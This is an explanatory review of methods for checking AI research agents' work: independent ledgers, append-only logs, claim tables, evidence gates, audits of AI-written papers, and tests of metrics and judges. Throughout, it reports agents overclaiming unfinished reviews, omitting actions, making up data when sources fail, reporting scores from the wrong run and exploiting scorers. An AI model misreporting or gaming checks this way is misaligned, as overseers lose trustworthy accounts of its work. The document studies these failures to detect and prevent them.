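An agent's summary leaves out most of what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with the logs of 5,115 sessions and found that the average report referred to 9.4% of the actions. Much of this omission is unavoidable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Reports that mislead readers about unfinished work are more worrying. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents told to review a set of files left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59–96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files.

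The record should come from the software around the agent, often called the harness, which passes messages to the model and runs its tool calls. *Audit-Grade Harness for Agent-driven Scientific Computation Workflows* describes a system that records each action in a log outside the agent, partly because agents sometimes make up plausible data when an external source returns an error. If that happens, the harness's log would still contain the error message.

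But the harness can leave things out too. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Some gaps involve no intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three, the harness rejects the message, prompts the model for a single call and records neither the message nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool calls that the model had made.

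Dai and colleagues then tested a second record, which they call a ledger. One part sits between the harness and the model and logs every message. The other logs every process the computer starts and every file that changes. The harness cannot write to either. A program compares the ledger with the harness's record and treats anything found only in the ledger as an omission and anything found only in the harness's record as a fabrication or an alteration. Using rules fixed in advance, the program caught 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. By comparison, a language model that read records from another set of runs detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered originals.

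The result has limits. In an earlier test, the exceptions Dai and colleagues had named beforehand were too narrow, and the program flagged 37 of 115 clean records. Each task also lasted at most seven minutes, much shorter than most training experiments. The ledger shows what happened but can't establish whether the research was good. For the 12%, it could confirm that the judge returned 60 deceptive labels, but not that the judge was correct.

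The project in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* is weaker in this respect because the research agent keeps the records itself. Many laboratories could improve on this with little effort by comparing the agent's list of runs with records that others already keep, such as the computing cluster's job history and the model provider's bill.

### Append-only logs and plans made in advance

An append-only log accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to edit or delete old ones. The usual way to make tampering visible is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

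hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of text. If someone deletes the 40th of 482 runs, every later hash stops matching. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping digital documents. The same idea also underlies Certificate Transparency, the public logs of the certificates that identify websites.

Whoever runs the log can still rewrite an entry and recompute every hash after it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log within the operator's own systems does not remove the need to trust the operator. Sending the latest hash to an outside time-stamping service makes later rewriting detectable.

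A hash chain also protects only the entries that were put in it. Dai and colleagues made a harness omit or invent messages as it wrote its record, and the hash chain still passed verification for all 28 false records. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, distinguishes integrity (nobody has changed the entries) from completeness (every event has an entry). Testing completeness requires a record that the agent does not write. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a hash-chained logging system, states that completeness is not one of its goals.

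Append-only storage is particularly useful for plans. If the plan for the deception experiment enters the log before the first result, the agent can't later change how it counts evasive answers without leaving a trace. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) records every planned run with its seed, model, settings and place in the order, and keeps interrupted runs in the log. The software blocks a run if the content tied to the plan has changed, which addresses the problem of a person approving one experiment and the computer running another.

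Plans can still allow for technical failures. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), the first runs of two studies stopped after repeated connection failures. The project closed both runs, kept their records and registered replacements with fresh seeds before restarting. A plan is weaker evidence if the agent could have run the experiment without reporting it before registering the plan. An outside record of computing jobs would help here too.

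### Models that do not answer the same way twice

If the judge in the example is a hosted model, it runs on a provider's servers and the researcher has little control over it. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that providers silently change their models, which alters the models' answers over time. The temperature setting controls how randomly a model picks its words, but setting it to zero does not guarantee identical answers, even for a model on one's own computer.

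*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much a model's next-word probabilities vary between repeated runs, on several kinds of graphics processor and with different numbers of simultaneous requests. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. This suggests that the deception judge would label clear cases the same way each time but might change its label on borderline ones. If it labeled 60 replies as deceptive on the first pass, it might label 57 or 63 on the second.

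The remedy is to store every raw output along with the model version, settings and date. Anyone can then recompute the 12% exactly from the stored labels, or have a different judge or a person label the stored replies and see whether the rate changes. The text changes only if someone queries the models again. The agent could still generate five sets of replies and store only the best one, so the archive also needs a log of all model calls.

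### How much research systems release

In the papers behind their 24 runnable systems, Ding and colleagues looked for prompts and selection policies as well as code and traces:

| Disclosure | Systems out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Code | 20 (83%) |
| Prompts | 17 (71%) |
| How the system selected the reported result | 16 (67%) |
| Seeds or execution traces | 9 (38%) |

The 38% is, if anything, too high, because a system counts if it releases either seeds or traces. Releasing a seed doesn't guarantee that a run can be repeated, and Ding and colleagues did not test whether any of the code still works. But some systems may keep good records without publishing them. Among the 19 systems for AI and machine learning research, the share is similar, at 42%.

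One person did most of the coding. A second person re-coded ten of the systems and agreed on 90% of the judgments about released files, but on only 60% of those about selection policy and 50% of those about how autonomous a system is. The second coder read only the abstracts, so the re-coding doesn't show whether the original full-text readings were correct. The contrast between code and traces seems fairly reliable because it is large and based on the released files, but the 67% for selection policy is much less certain.

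### The PROOF Ladder

Barnes calls the six-level scale the PROOF Ladder. It describes how well researchers have documented and controlled AI's role in a project. Each level includes the requirements of those below it.

| Level | Name | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Self-consistent | Code and data are under version control and agree with each other; tests cover most of the code, ideally at least 95% |
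| 2 | Published | The data are public, with a full statement of how the researchers used and controlled AI |
| 3 | Reproducible | The authors publish instructions and hashes, and have regenerated the results themselves |
| 4 | Traceable | A public history covers every file from raw data to figure, with AI transcripts and a "supervision log" of the steps people took without AI |
| 5 | Regenerated | A new analysis with a different AI agent gives results within ranges that the authors published in advance |
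| 6 | Attested | Trusted independent researchers publicly confirm that they have regenerated the results with several agents |

Barnes says the scale does not certify accuracy, even at level 6, and that its levels are somewhat arbitrary. It is not yet known whether reaching higher levels takes less effort than doing the research without AI.

For agent-run experiments, the step from level 3 to level 4 probably matters most. An agent could try 40 training methods, delete 39 and still reach level 3, because that level only requires instructions that regenerate the published result. Level 4 requires the full history, and Barnes notes that a project has to plan for it from the start, so it makes sense to record at that standard even if the researchers expect to publish much less. Level 3 also fits poorly with hosted models, because an experiment that depends on one can be repeated byte for byte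 only from the model's stored replies.

### Storage, privacy and logs nobody reads

Text takes little space to store. If an agent tries 150 methods on the deception problem and each produces 1,000 replies of about a kilobyte, the replies take up 150 megabytes. Trained models are larger. A model with a billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes 2 gigabytes, so keeping all 150 would take 300 gigabytes. A laboratory short of space could keep all the text and only the models it reports on, though retraining the others may not give identical copies. The ledger in the study by Dai and colleagues needed at least 1.08 times the space of the records it checked. As they stored it, it took 2.78 times the space, because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step.

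Privacy can be harder to manage because raw replies from a model provider may include technical details that identify the organization and its workspace, as happened in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*. The paper keeps the full archive private, publishes a redacted copy, and links each released file to the original by its hash. An outsider can then check a disputed file if the researchers agree to show the original. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of every entry and lets the owner reveal entries one at a time. With both methods, outsiders can't see some of the evidence unless the owner cooperates.

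Barnes warns that excessive logging makes important messages hard for people to find, and more material does not necessarily help an AI reader either. When Dai and colleagues gave language models the ledger as well as the harness's record, their success at naming the fault in a run changed by two points or less in the main set of runs, and one model's fell by six points in another set. The ledger was useful when a program compared it with the record line by line. This is a reason to store nearly everything in a form that software can search, and to show people a short list of mismatches, missing runs and stale files.

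## How can each claim be tied to the run behind it?

Even with a complete log, a reader may be unable to check a particular claim. Suppose the deception report includes the sentence "the new method reduced deceptive answers to 12%", and the log contains three runs that ended near 12%. The reader has to guess which run the sentence refers to. No line in the log corresponds to the sentence "the method makes models more honest". Rasheed and colleagues argue that logs record actions and outputs but not how a piece of evidence supports a claim, so somebody has to work that out afterwards.

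### A table of claims

A claim table ties each claim to its run in advance. It lists every checkable statement in the report with an identifier, a source file, the computation that leads from the file to the statement, and a status. The status is "planned" if the agent committed to testing the claim before seeing any results, and "exploratory" if the idea came later. The last column of the table below shows what a checker finds on opening the source file.

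| ID | Claim | Source and computation | Status | What the checker finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | The test set has 500 items | Test file: count the items | Planned | 500 |
| C2 | The untrained model gave 30% deceptive answers | First label file: 150/500 | Planned | 30% |
| C3 | The trained model gave 12% deceptive answers | Second label file: 60/500 | Planned | 12% |
| C4 | The rate fell by 18 points | Results file: 30 − 12 | Planned | 18 |
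| C5 | Training ran for 3,000 steps | Training log: last step | Planned | 2,000 |
| C6 | Other seeds give similar results | None | Planned | No such run |
| C7 | The judge agrees with human labels | A file that no longer exists | Planned | Nothing to open |
| C8 | The model's general ability is unchanged | None | Exploratory | No such test |
| C9 | The fall is similar for every topic | Label files: rate by topic | Exploratory | The rate rose for one topic in five |
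| C10 | The method makes models more honest | Results file: the 18-point fall | Planned | One model, one measure |

The status column shows readers where selective reporting is possible. In the five papers from *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, the agents marked 54 of 83 claims as exploratory, which readers could not easily have guessed from the prose.

Some designs record more. The claim entries in *From Prose to Properties* (2026) also give the conditions under which the claim should hold and what would disprove it. The project adds a small program that checks whether the evidence passes. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) keeps the claim, its evidence and the result of each check as separate records, so a later check can overturn a claim without changing the earlier records.

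### Coverage and soundness

Such a table shows provenance coverage, the share of claims with a complete path to evidence. Rasheed and colleagues pair it with provenance soundness, the share of links in which the source supports the claim. They give each link a support score between 0 and 1 and count it as sound above a threshold that depends on the field. For most claims in the deception report, comparing two numbers is enough to check whether the source supports the claim.

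Seven of the ten claims lead to a source that a checker can open, and four of those seven sources support what the report claims:

coverage = 7/10 = 0.70

soundness = 4/7 ≈ 0.57

Neither score means much alone. If the agent deleted the links for C5, C9 and C10, soundness would rise to 4/4 while coverage fell to 4/10, and the report would be no more accurate. An agent could also raise both scores by adding trivial claims about file sizes. C10, the claim most readers care about, counts no more than the claim about the number of test items. Publishing the table along with the two scores therefore seems wise.

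### Numbers that code puts into the report

The simplest way to tie a number to its run is never to let the agent type it. For the deception report, this would work as follows:

1. The scoring script saves 60/500 in a results file under a name such as `rate_trained`.
2. The agent writes that name in its draft where the number should go.
3. A build script compares the results file with its recorded hash, reads the value and puts "12%" into the text.
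4. If the results file changes, the next build changes the report or stops with an error.

*EnvOS* (2026), a paper on auditing agents that operate computers, has a ledger that lists the value, source file and hash behind each number inserted into the paper. One command regenerates the ledger, tables and figures, compiles the paper and runs the verification. Wording can also be linked to the data. In *AI-Assisted Authoring for Transparent, Data-Driven Documents* (2026), the phrase "does not further improve" changes to "further improves" if the results change.

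This prevents copying errors and out-of-date values, but the agent still chooses which value to insert and, usually, what to write around it. *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes data-to-paper, an early system that linked numbers in a manuscript to the lines of code that produced them, by way of a formula, a table and an output file. When the system chose its own questions and wrote ten papers, the tables matched the analysis in all ten, but two papers had fundamental errors. One misinterpreted a correct analysis, and the other drew conclusions from a wrong one. The system used models from 2024 or earlier, so the error rate is out of date, but a correct table can still accompany a wrong conclusion.

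### A gate that blocks claims without a finished run

A gate is a program that keeps a claim out of the report until certain evidence exists. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Ruiying Chen, 2025) puts one gate before the experiment and one after it.

Before any code runs, the agent writes a contract naming a run identifier, the metrics with their allowed ranges, and the files the run must produce. The approval gate rejects contracts with missing fields or placeholders such as "TBD", and three reviewing agents must all agree. After the run, the verification gate queries MLflow, a program for tracking experiments, to check that the run exists, that its status is "finished", and that every required file is there. If the contract requires it, the gate also checks that the metrics are within their ranges. The agent gets at most two retries at each stage.

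EviBound's test used eight short tasks and one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in three setups:

| Setup | Tasks verified | Tasks counted as false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts asking the agent to criticize its own work | 0 of 8 | 8 |
| Verification gate only | 5 or 6 of 8 | 2 |
| Both gates | 7 of 8 | 0 (1 blocked before it ran) |

With prompts alone, the agent claimed success on all eight tasks, but none passed verification. With both gates, seven passed, and total running time rose only from 24 to 26 minutes.

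The contrast is weaker than it looks. Logging to MLflow was optional in the prompt-only setup, and a task counted as verified only if MLflow had a record of it, so some of the eight may have been real work that the agent never logged. The paper also gives two different totals for the middle setup and describes the same task numbers inconsistently.

The benefit of the approval gate is also doubtful. In the middle setup, the verification gate stopped both "false claims", but only after the runs had finished, so the approval gate mainly saved computing time. The middle setup completed and verified the only task that the approval gate permanently blocked.

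A more basic limit is that the published algorithm checks whether a metric falls within a range, not whether it matches the number in the report. If the contract for the deception experiment allowed any rate from 0 to 1, a report of 12% would pass even if the run had logged 25%. EviBound shows that a program can reliably require a finished run and its files, which would stop C6, C7 and C8 in the table above, but not necessarily C5 or C9.

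Different kinds of claim can require different evidence. *ResearchLoop* (Xia and Wang, 2026) requires only a specification and a ledger entry for the claim "the protocol records artifact hashes", but it requires controlled runs, a fixed baseline and audit labels for "ResearchLoop reduces unsupported claims". A claim that fails stays in the ledger, marked as blocked or contradicted, so the failure remains visible.

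In their own test on 16 report-writing tasks, the full protocol lowered the share of unsupported claims by 8.4 percentage points compared with an unstructured prompt, a 63% relative reduction. The difference across tasks was not statistically significant at the usual level (p = 0.08). The scoring script also counted a claim as supported if it carried a trace to evidence, which the protocol requires agents to provide. The result is therefore better evidence that more claims had traces than that more claims were sound.

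### A verifier that weakens claims

Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, go further and compare the content of each claim with its source. ScientistOne is a research system from Google that reads the literature, develops a solution and writes a paper. It handles claims in five steps:

1. A language model drafts an outline in which every factual claim has a tag that points to a log line, a score, a cited paper or the result of an extra run.
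2. A program checks that each tagged source exists and that the reported score is that of the best run.
3. A language model looks for exaggeration, contradictions and missing comparisons, and another call rewrites the outline.
4. After the system has written the full text, a Claim Verifier checks every claim again. It compares numbers with the log, asks a language model whether a cited paper's abstract supports the sentence, and looks for overlapping text to check descriptions of the method.
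5. The system rewrites sentences that go beyond their source and deletes those that nothing supports.

*Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), Google's summary of the work, says the aim is to restate an excessive claim conservatively instead of removing it. In the deception report, C9 might become "the rate fell for four of five topics", and C10 "the method lowered the measured rate of deceptive answers in one model".

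Across 15 papers, the verifier traced 627 of 639 numerical claims (98.1%) to a matching log line, and most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as the "80" in the name of a graphics processor. But the verifier allows a 5% relative error, so it would accept a claim of 12.5% when the logged value is 12%. The system also strips the tags from the finished paper, so an outsider needs the tagged draft to trace a number to its log line.

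### The audit of 75 papers

Meng and colleagues also audited finished papers from ScientistOne and four open-source systems. Each system wrote 15 papers, three on each of five computer-systems problems, using the same language model. The audit made four checks:

- **Score verification:** does the submitted code reach the reported score when the auditors run it again? They left out one problem whose score depends on the speed of the hardware, so 12 papers per system remain.
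- **Specification violation:** does the code break the rules of the task, for example by exploiting the scorer? A majority of five language model judgments decides.
- **Reference verification:** does each cited work exist?
- **Method-code alignment:** does the paper describe the algorithm that the code implements? Language models decide this by majority too.

| System | Scores verified | Papers with violations | Nonexistent references | Method matches code |
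|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12/12 | 0/15 | 0/337 | 14/15 |
| AI Scientist v2 | 5/12 | 10/15 | 0/159 | 5/15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5/12 | 0/15 | 3/196 | 3/15 |
| DeepScientist | 11/12 | 0/15 | 42/201 | 5/15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9/12 | 1/15 | 21/222 | 12/15 |

Four papers by AI Scientist v2 show why a link needs to lead to the right run, not just any real run. In each, the writing stage took a score from a different stage of the search than the submitted solution came from. One paper reports 25.39, which a real run produced, but the solution it describes scored 22.79. Checking only that the number appears somewhere in the logs would have missed this error.

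ScientistOne's lead should be treated with caution because its developers designed the audit, built the system to meet the same standard and adapted the competing systems to the benchmark. Meng and colleagues themselves advise against comparing AI Scientist v2 with the others on violations and method-code alignment, because its design is poorly suited to these tasks. Some of AutoResearchClaw's scores failed because helper files were missing when the auditors re-ran the code. People confirmed every failure that the first three checks flagged, so those failures are probably real, but nobody measured how many failures the audit missed.

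The one ScientistOne paper that failed on alignment described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but its code was a fixed routing rule that never called one. Google's summary cites this phrase as an example of what the baseline systems got wrong, although the source for it is about ScientistOne.

### A perfect link to a bad number

An intact link between a claim and its source can be weak evidence that the claim is true. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) tested a verifier that accepts claims that share enough words with their sources. The verifier rejected all 144 cases of tampering with the structure of the record, but it also accepted all 16 claims written to exploit the word matching. A verifier that interpreted text better would catch more of these claims, but it would not help when the source itself is misleading.

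The reviewer in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* reproduced the reported numbers in all five first drafts, but its main objections were about interpretation. In one draft, the agent reported that satellite data improved the matching of similar wetlands. It had also run a control with shuffled satellite data, which changed the result about as much as the real data did. The agent had written a rule in advance for qualifying the claim in such a case, but the abstract left out the qualification. After the review, the agent wrote that it had not established an improvement.

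In other cases the metric is flawed. One problem in Google's audit asks for a table layout that lets a language model reuse earlier computation. A ScientistOne solution raised its score by shuffling columns within blocks of rows. The official scorer did not detect this because it checked only the number of rows and characters. The score was reproducible, so the paper passed score verification. Only one of five judges flagged the code, so the audit counted no violation.

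The same can happen to the 12% if the trained model refuses half of the 500 questions and the metric counts a refusal as not deceptive. The run finished, the hashes match, code inserted the number, and the verifier finds 60/500 at the location listed in the claim table. But the model answered only 250 questions, so its 60 deceptive answers are 24% of those, not far below the original 30%. To discover this, a checker has to read some of the replies or test the scoring code on a few refusals.

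## How do you test that a metric measures what it says?

Reading a few replies would reveal the refusals, but by then the faulty metric may have scored many other methods. If an agent tries 150 training methods and one script computes every deception rate, an error in the script affects all 150 results. It also affects which method wins, because methods that make the model refuse more often rank higher.

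SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark for coding agents, shows how long such errors can go unnoticed. Each of its 500 problems comes from a resolved issue in an open-source Python project. A model receives the issue description and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its changes satisfy hidden tests. Three experts reviewed every problem before the benchmark came out in August 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests, the description or both in 82 of them (59.4%).

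In 49 of the 82, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In 26, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description did not specify. One description covers a single bug, but the tests also check the fixes for two others. The remaining seven had other problems.

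Problems that a strong model keeps failing are more likely to be flawed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Still, the 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Some models did pass flawed problems, apparently because they had seen the solutions in training.

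The audit looked at problems that o3 often failed, so it reveals little about tests that accept bad solutions. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* mentions a study by METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI agents, in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench Verified. This doesn't mean that half the solutions were wrong, since maintainers can reject working code for other reasons, such as poor style. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken too.

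### A hundred unreadable verdicts

A metric can also go wrong in one line of code. Suppose the researcher tells the judge in the deception experiment to answer either DECEPTIVE or HONEST, but for 100 of the 500 items it writes something else, such as "Hard to say". The agent has written this scoring function:

```python
def deception_rate(verdicts):
    return verdicts.count("DECEPTIVE") / len(verdicts)
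```

The function finds 60 deceptive verdicts, divides by 500 and returns 12%. It has silently treated the 100 unreadable verdicts as honest. Other treatments give very different results:

| Treatment of the 100 unreadable verdicts | Calculation | Deception rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as honest | 60/500 | 12% |
| Leave them out | 60/400 | 15% |
| Count them as deceptive | 160/500 | 32% |

The reported 12% is the lowest rate consistent with the data, and the highest is 32%. The 15% is a fair estimate only if deception is equally common among the unreadable items, which is doubtful because the judge may fail most often on evasive answers. If all the verdicts on the untrained model were readable, its rate was 30%, so the data don't rule out that training made the model slightly more deceptive. Labeling the 100 stored replies by hand could narrow the range.

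A unit test with five verdicts would have caught the error:

```python
def test_unreadable_verdict():
    verdicts = ["DECEPTIVE", "HONEST", "HONEST", "HONEST", "Hard to say"]
    assert deception_rate(verdicts) == 0.25
```

One of the four readable verdicts is deceptive, so the right answer is 0.25. The agent's function returns 0.20 and the test fails. This version passes:

```python
def deception_rate(verdicts):
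    deceptive = verdicts.count("DECEPTIVE")
    readable = deceptive + verdicts.count("HONEST")
    return deceptive / readable if readable > 0 else None
```

On the full data it returns 15%. The report should also give the number of unreadable verdicts, since readers need it to work out the range from 12% to 32%.

### Small cases, edge cases and properties

The five-verdict test is small enough for a person to work out the answer by hand. It helps to choose numbers for which different mistakes give different answers. A function that swapped the two labels would still return 50% on two deceptive and two honest verdicts, but on one deceptive and three honest verdicts it would return 75% instead of 25%.

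Edge cases are unusual inputs, such as an empty list or a tie, that the programmer may not have thought about. Property tests check a relationship that must hold for any input, so nobody needs to know the right answer in advance. For the deception rate, they might look like this:

| Type | Test | Error it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Edge case | An empty list gives no rate, not 0% | A crashed run looks perfectly honest |
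| Edge case | All verdicts are unreadable | The function crashes or returns 0% |
| Edge case | The judge gives scores from 1 to 10, and one reply scores exactly at the cutoff | The code has `>` where the description says "at least" |
| Property | Shuffling the verdicts leaves the rate unchanged | The code pairs verdicts with the wrong items |
| Property | Including every verdict twice leaves the rate unchanged | The code divides by a fixed 500 |
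| Property | The deceptive, honest and unreadable shares add up to 100% | The code drops some items or counts them twice |

The last property would also have exposed the unreadable verdicts, because the deceptive share of all items (12%) and the honest share (68%, or 340 of 500) leave 20% unaccounted for. But checking properties can't show that a value is right, since a function that always returned 12% would pass the tests for shuffling and doubling.

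The scoring rule in *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), a study of agents that reproduce social science results, shows why metrics need testing on edge cases. The rule grades each reproduced number from A to F, mostly by its percentage difference from the original. Percentages become unstable near zero, so the rule uses the absolute difference for originals below 0.001. This is sensible, but it makes grades jump at that threshold. If the original is 0.0009 and the agent produces 0.0019, the difference of 0.001 gets an A. If the original is 0.0011 and the agent produces 0.0021, the same difference is graded E because it is 91% of the original.

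A table whose numbers are all missing gets an F, but the rule leaves such tables out of the paper's average. An agent that reproduced one table perfectly and produced nothing for the other nine could therefore get an A for the paper. The researchers may want this if they report missing tables separately, but a reader who sees only the A would probably misunderstand it.

### Comparison with a reference implementation

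If a trusted program already computes the same quantity, a checker can run it and the code being tested on the same inputs and compare the outputs. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, 2026), a field report from OpenAI and academic partners, describes eight projects that used coding agents on scientific software. Agents did best when there was such an external reference to check against. The project teams reported their own results, and nobody replicated them independently.

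One team had agents rewrite STAR, a program of more than 20,000 lines that finds where short stretches of sequenced RNA, called reads, belong in a genome. The team ran the old and new programs on 10,000 yeast reads and compared five fields of the output. Their outputs matched for 99.8% of reads, excluding cases where STAR chooses randomly between equally good positions.

The agents got stuck at about 90% agreement. Several bugs overlapped, so fixing one made agreement worse, and the agent would then undo the fix. To solve this, the team had both programs print their intermediate steps for individual reads, which showed where they diverged. One of the bugs was a `>=` where STAR uses `>`, which makes a difference only when two values are equal.

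The 99.8% covers only the five fields. When the team ran the new program inside a full analysis pipeline, they found errors in other outputs, including one that doubled the reported average quality of the reads. A checker can miss errors in a deception metric in the same way if it compares only the final rate. Two programs can both report 12% but label different sets of 60 replies as deceptive, so it is better to compare the labels item by item.

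Exact agreement is impossible for programs that draw random numbers. Another team rewrote bayesm, a package of statistical models used in economics, and had agents add new sampling methods. The team compared average estimates and accepted differences of up to 0.25 standard deviations. Two bugs in the new methods passed this check:

- The code used one divided by a variance where it needed the variance. On the first test model, all the parameters had a similar spread and another part of the program compensated for the error. The bug became visible on a second model, where one parameter's spread was about nine times that of the others.
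- Another error biased an estimate of covariance, which the comparison of averages did not include. The team found it with simulation-based calibration. This method generates many datasets from known parameter values, fits the model to each one, and checks where the true value ranks among the program's random draws. The ranks should be evenly spread, but here they were lopsided.

Two sets of results can correlate closely and still disagree. The first version of another bayesm extension produced predictions that correlated at 0.991 with the original's, yet 11 of its 14 average coefficients were outside the tolerance. Correlation also ignores constant shifts, so if a new judge scored every reply two points higher than the old one, their scores would correlate perfectly but give different deception rates.

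Comparing a metric's code with a reference program can reveal differences, but someone still has to decide which program is right. ROUGE is a family of metrics that score a machine-written summary by the words and phrases it shares with a human one. In *ROUGE 2.0*, Ganesan (2018) compared a new version with the original program and found that the original adds 1 to all counts for phrases of two or more words. The published formula doesn't mention this, and Ganesan decided not to copy it. If 3 of 10 such phrases match, the formula gives 3/10, or 30%, while adding 1 to both counts gives 4/11, or 36%.

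A popular reference implementation can still be wrong. *The Effect of Third Party Implementations on Reproducibility* (2023) compared six unofficial versions of GRU4Rec, a recommendation algorithm, with the official code. One implemented a different architecture. The other five lacked important features, and four of them also had bugs that hurt performance. An experiment that used one of these versions as its baseline could have made a new method look better than it was.

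### Coding errors and choices of definition

Two programs can score the same text differently without either being wrong. BLEU, long the dominant metric in machine translation, measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. The score depends on details such as how the program splits the text into words. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored the same German-to-English translations with different common settings and got scores from 31.2 to 33.0. Many papers at the time reported gains smaller than this difference as progress. In another case, using two reference translations instead of one raised the score from 22.04 to 25.25.

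These scores are all correct, but it would be a mistake to compare a 31.2 from one paper with a 33.0 from another. Post checked seven well-cited papers and could not clearly determine the settings used in four. Post's remedy was SacreBLEU, a tool that processes the reference text itself and prints a short string listing the settings, test set and software version. Papers could report a deception rate with a similar string showing how the code treats unreadable verdicts, refusals and evasive answers.

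A unit test can catch a coding error, which is a mismatch between the code and the stated definition. Choosing a definition means deciding between reasonable rules, and a test can only enforce the rule somebody picked. For example, counting unreadable verdicts as honest is a coding error if the report's definition excludes them. If the report doesn't mention them, it is a bad and undisclosed choice of definition.

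How a researcher counts cheating can matter more than most bugs. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks properly and passes another 20 by cheating. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure, and 62.5% if the researcher drops those 20 tasks. The same code could compute all three rates correctly. The 70% rate measures how often the agent satisfies the scorer, while the 50% rate is closer to what most people would call ability. Even so, the agent might have solved some of the 20 tasks properly if it had been unable to cheat. The plan should therefore specify which counting rule gives the main result, and the report should give the other rates next to it.

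### Testing a judge

Unit tests can check the code around a language model judge but not the model's judgments. Checking those requires replies that people have labeled.

Leave aside the unreadable verdicts, and suppose people label 150 random replies from the untrained model. They find 50 deceptive and 100 honest. The judge flags 40 of the 50 deceptive replies (80%) and 5 of the 100 honest ones (5%). Its overall accuracy is 90%, which sounds good, but a judge that called every reply honest would reach 67% without detecting anything. The error rates for each class are more useful because they allow the checker to estimate the true rate of deception:

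true rate = (judged rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

This gives (0.30 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 33%, for the untrained model and (0.12 − 0.05)/0.75, or 9%, for the trained model. Deception would then have fallen by 24 percentage points, more than the 18 the agent reported.

But the second calculation assumes that the judge is equally good at detecting deception in both models. Training may have made the deception subtler instead of rarer. If the judge detects only 30% of the trained model's deceptive replies, the true rate is (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.30 − 0.05), or 28%, and most of the improvement disappears. The human-labeled set therefore needs replies from both models, and enough deceptive and honest ones. A detection rate of 80% estimated from 50 deceptive replies has a standard error of about 6 points, and 150 random replies from the trained model might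 contain only 14 deceptive ones if its true rate is 9%.

Published tests of judges show how much an overall accuracy figure can hide. *PaperRepro* (2026) uses an agent system to score the reproducibility of social science papers from 1 to 4. Its scores matched the human-derived labels, which come from *REPRO-Bench* (2025), for 44.6% of papers. Most errors involved the middle scores, which are reserved for minor faults in the code (2) and minor reporting issues such as rounding (3). PaperRepro also sometimes gave a high score when the code departed substantially from the paper, which would be more harmful than confusing a 2 with a 3. The labels are imperfect too. *REPRO-Bench* reports that its lead author assigned them alone, based on published reproduction reports. If a second person had also labeled some of the papers, the disagreements between the two would have indicated how accurate a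 judge could reasonably be expected to be.

Planting known errors is another way to test a judge. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) planted a different error in each of seven copies of a project and had language models grade every copy three times. The unchanged version received 95% on average. Only one error lowered the mark substantially, a script that generated random numbers and labelled them as earthquake data from the US Geological Survey. A headline that contradicted the finding did not lower it much, and neither did a test script that read the data without checking anything. The graders may have noticed these errors but considered them minor, since the mark covered the whole project. A judge that answers a separate question about each type of error would be easier to test and probably more useful.

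Grading the same answer repeatedly tests whether a judge gives it the same verdict each time. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) stores 3,456 verdicts on answers to 24 exam questions, and labels each verdict with the answer sheet, the judge and the repeat number. A checker can use these labels to tell whether two verdicts differ because the judges differ or because one judge changed its verdict. Another 96 grading reports come from judges that had only an answer key or no guidance, so a checker can also measure the effect of the rubric.

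In the deception experiment, the judge might label all 500 replies three times and be inconsistent on 60 of them. If those 60 labels were coin flips, the number of deceptive verdicts would have a standard deviation of √(60 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 4, which is 0.8 percentage points. Noise of that size could easily produce a fall of one point, but it is too small to explain a fall of 18. The 60 replies are also good candidates for a person to read. Even consistent labels can be wrong, because a judge can make the same mistake every time.

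### Breaking the code on purpose

A passing test is reassuring only if it would fail when the code is wrong. Mutation testing checks this by making a small change to the code, such as replacing `<` with `>`, and running the tests again. At least one test should fail, which means the tests have caught the changed code, or "mutant". If they all still pass, the mutant has survived and the tests probably have a gap.

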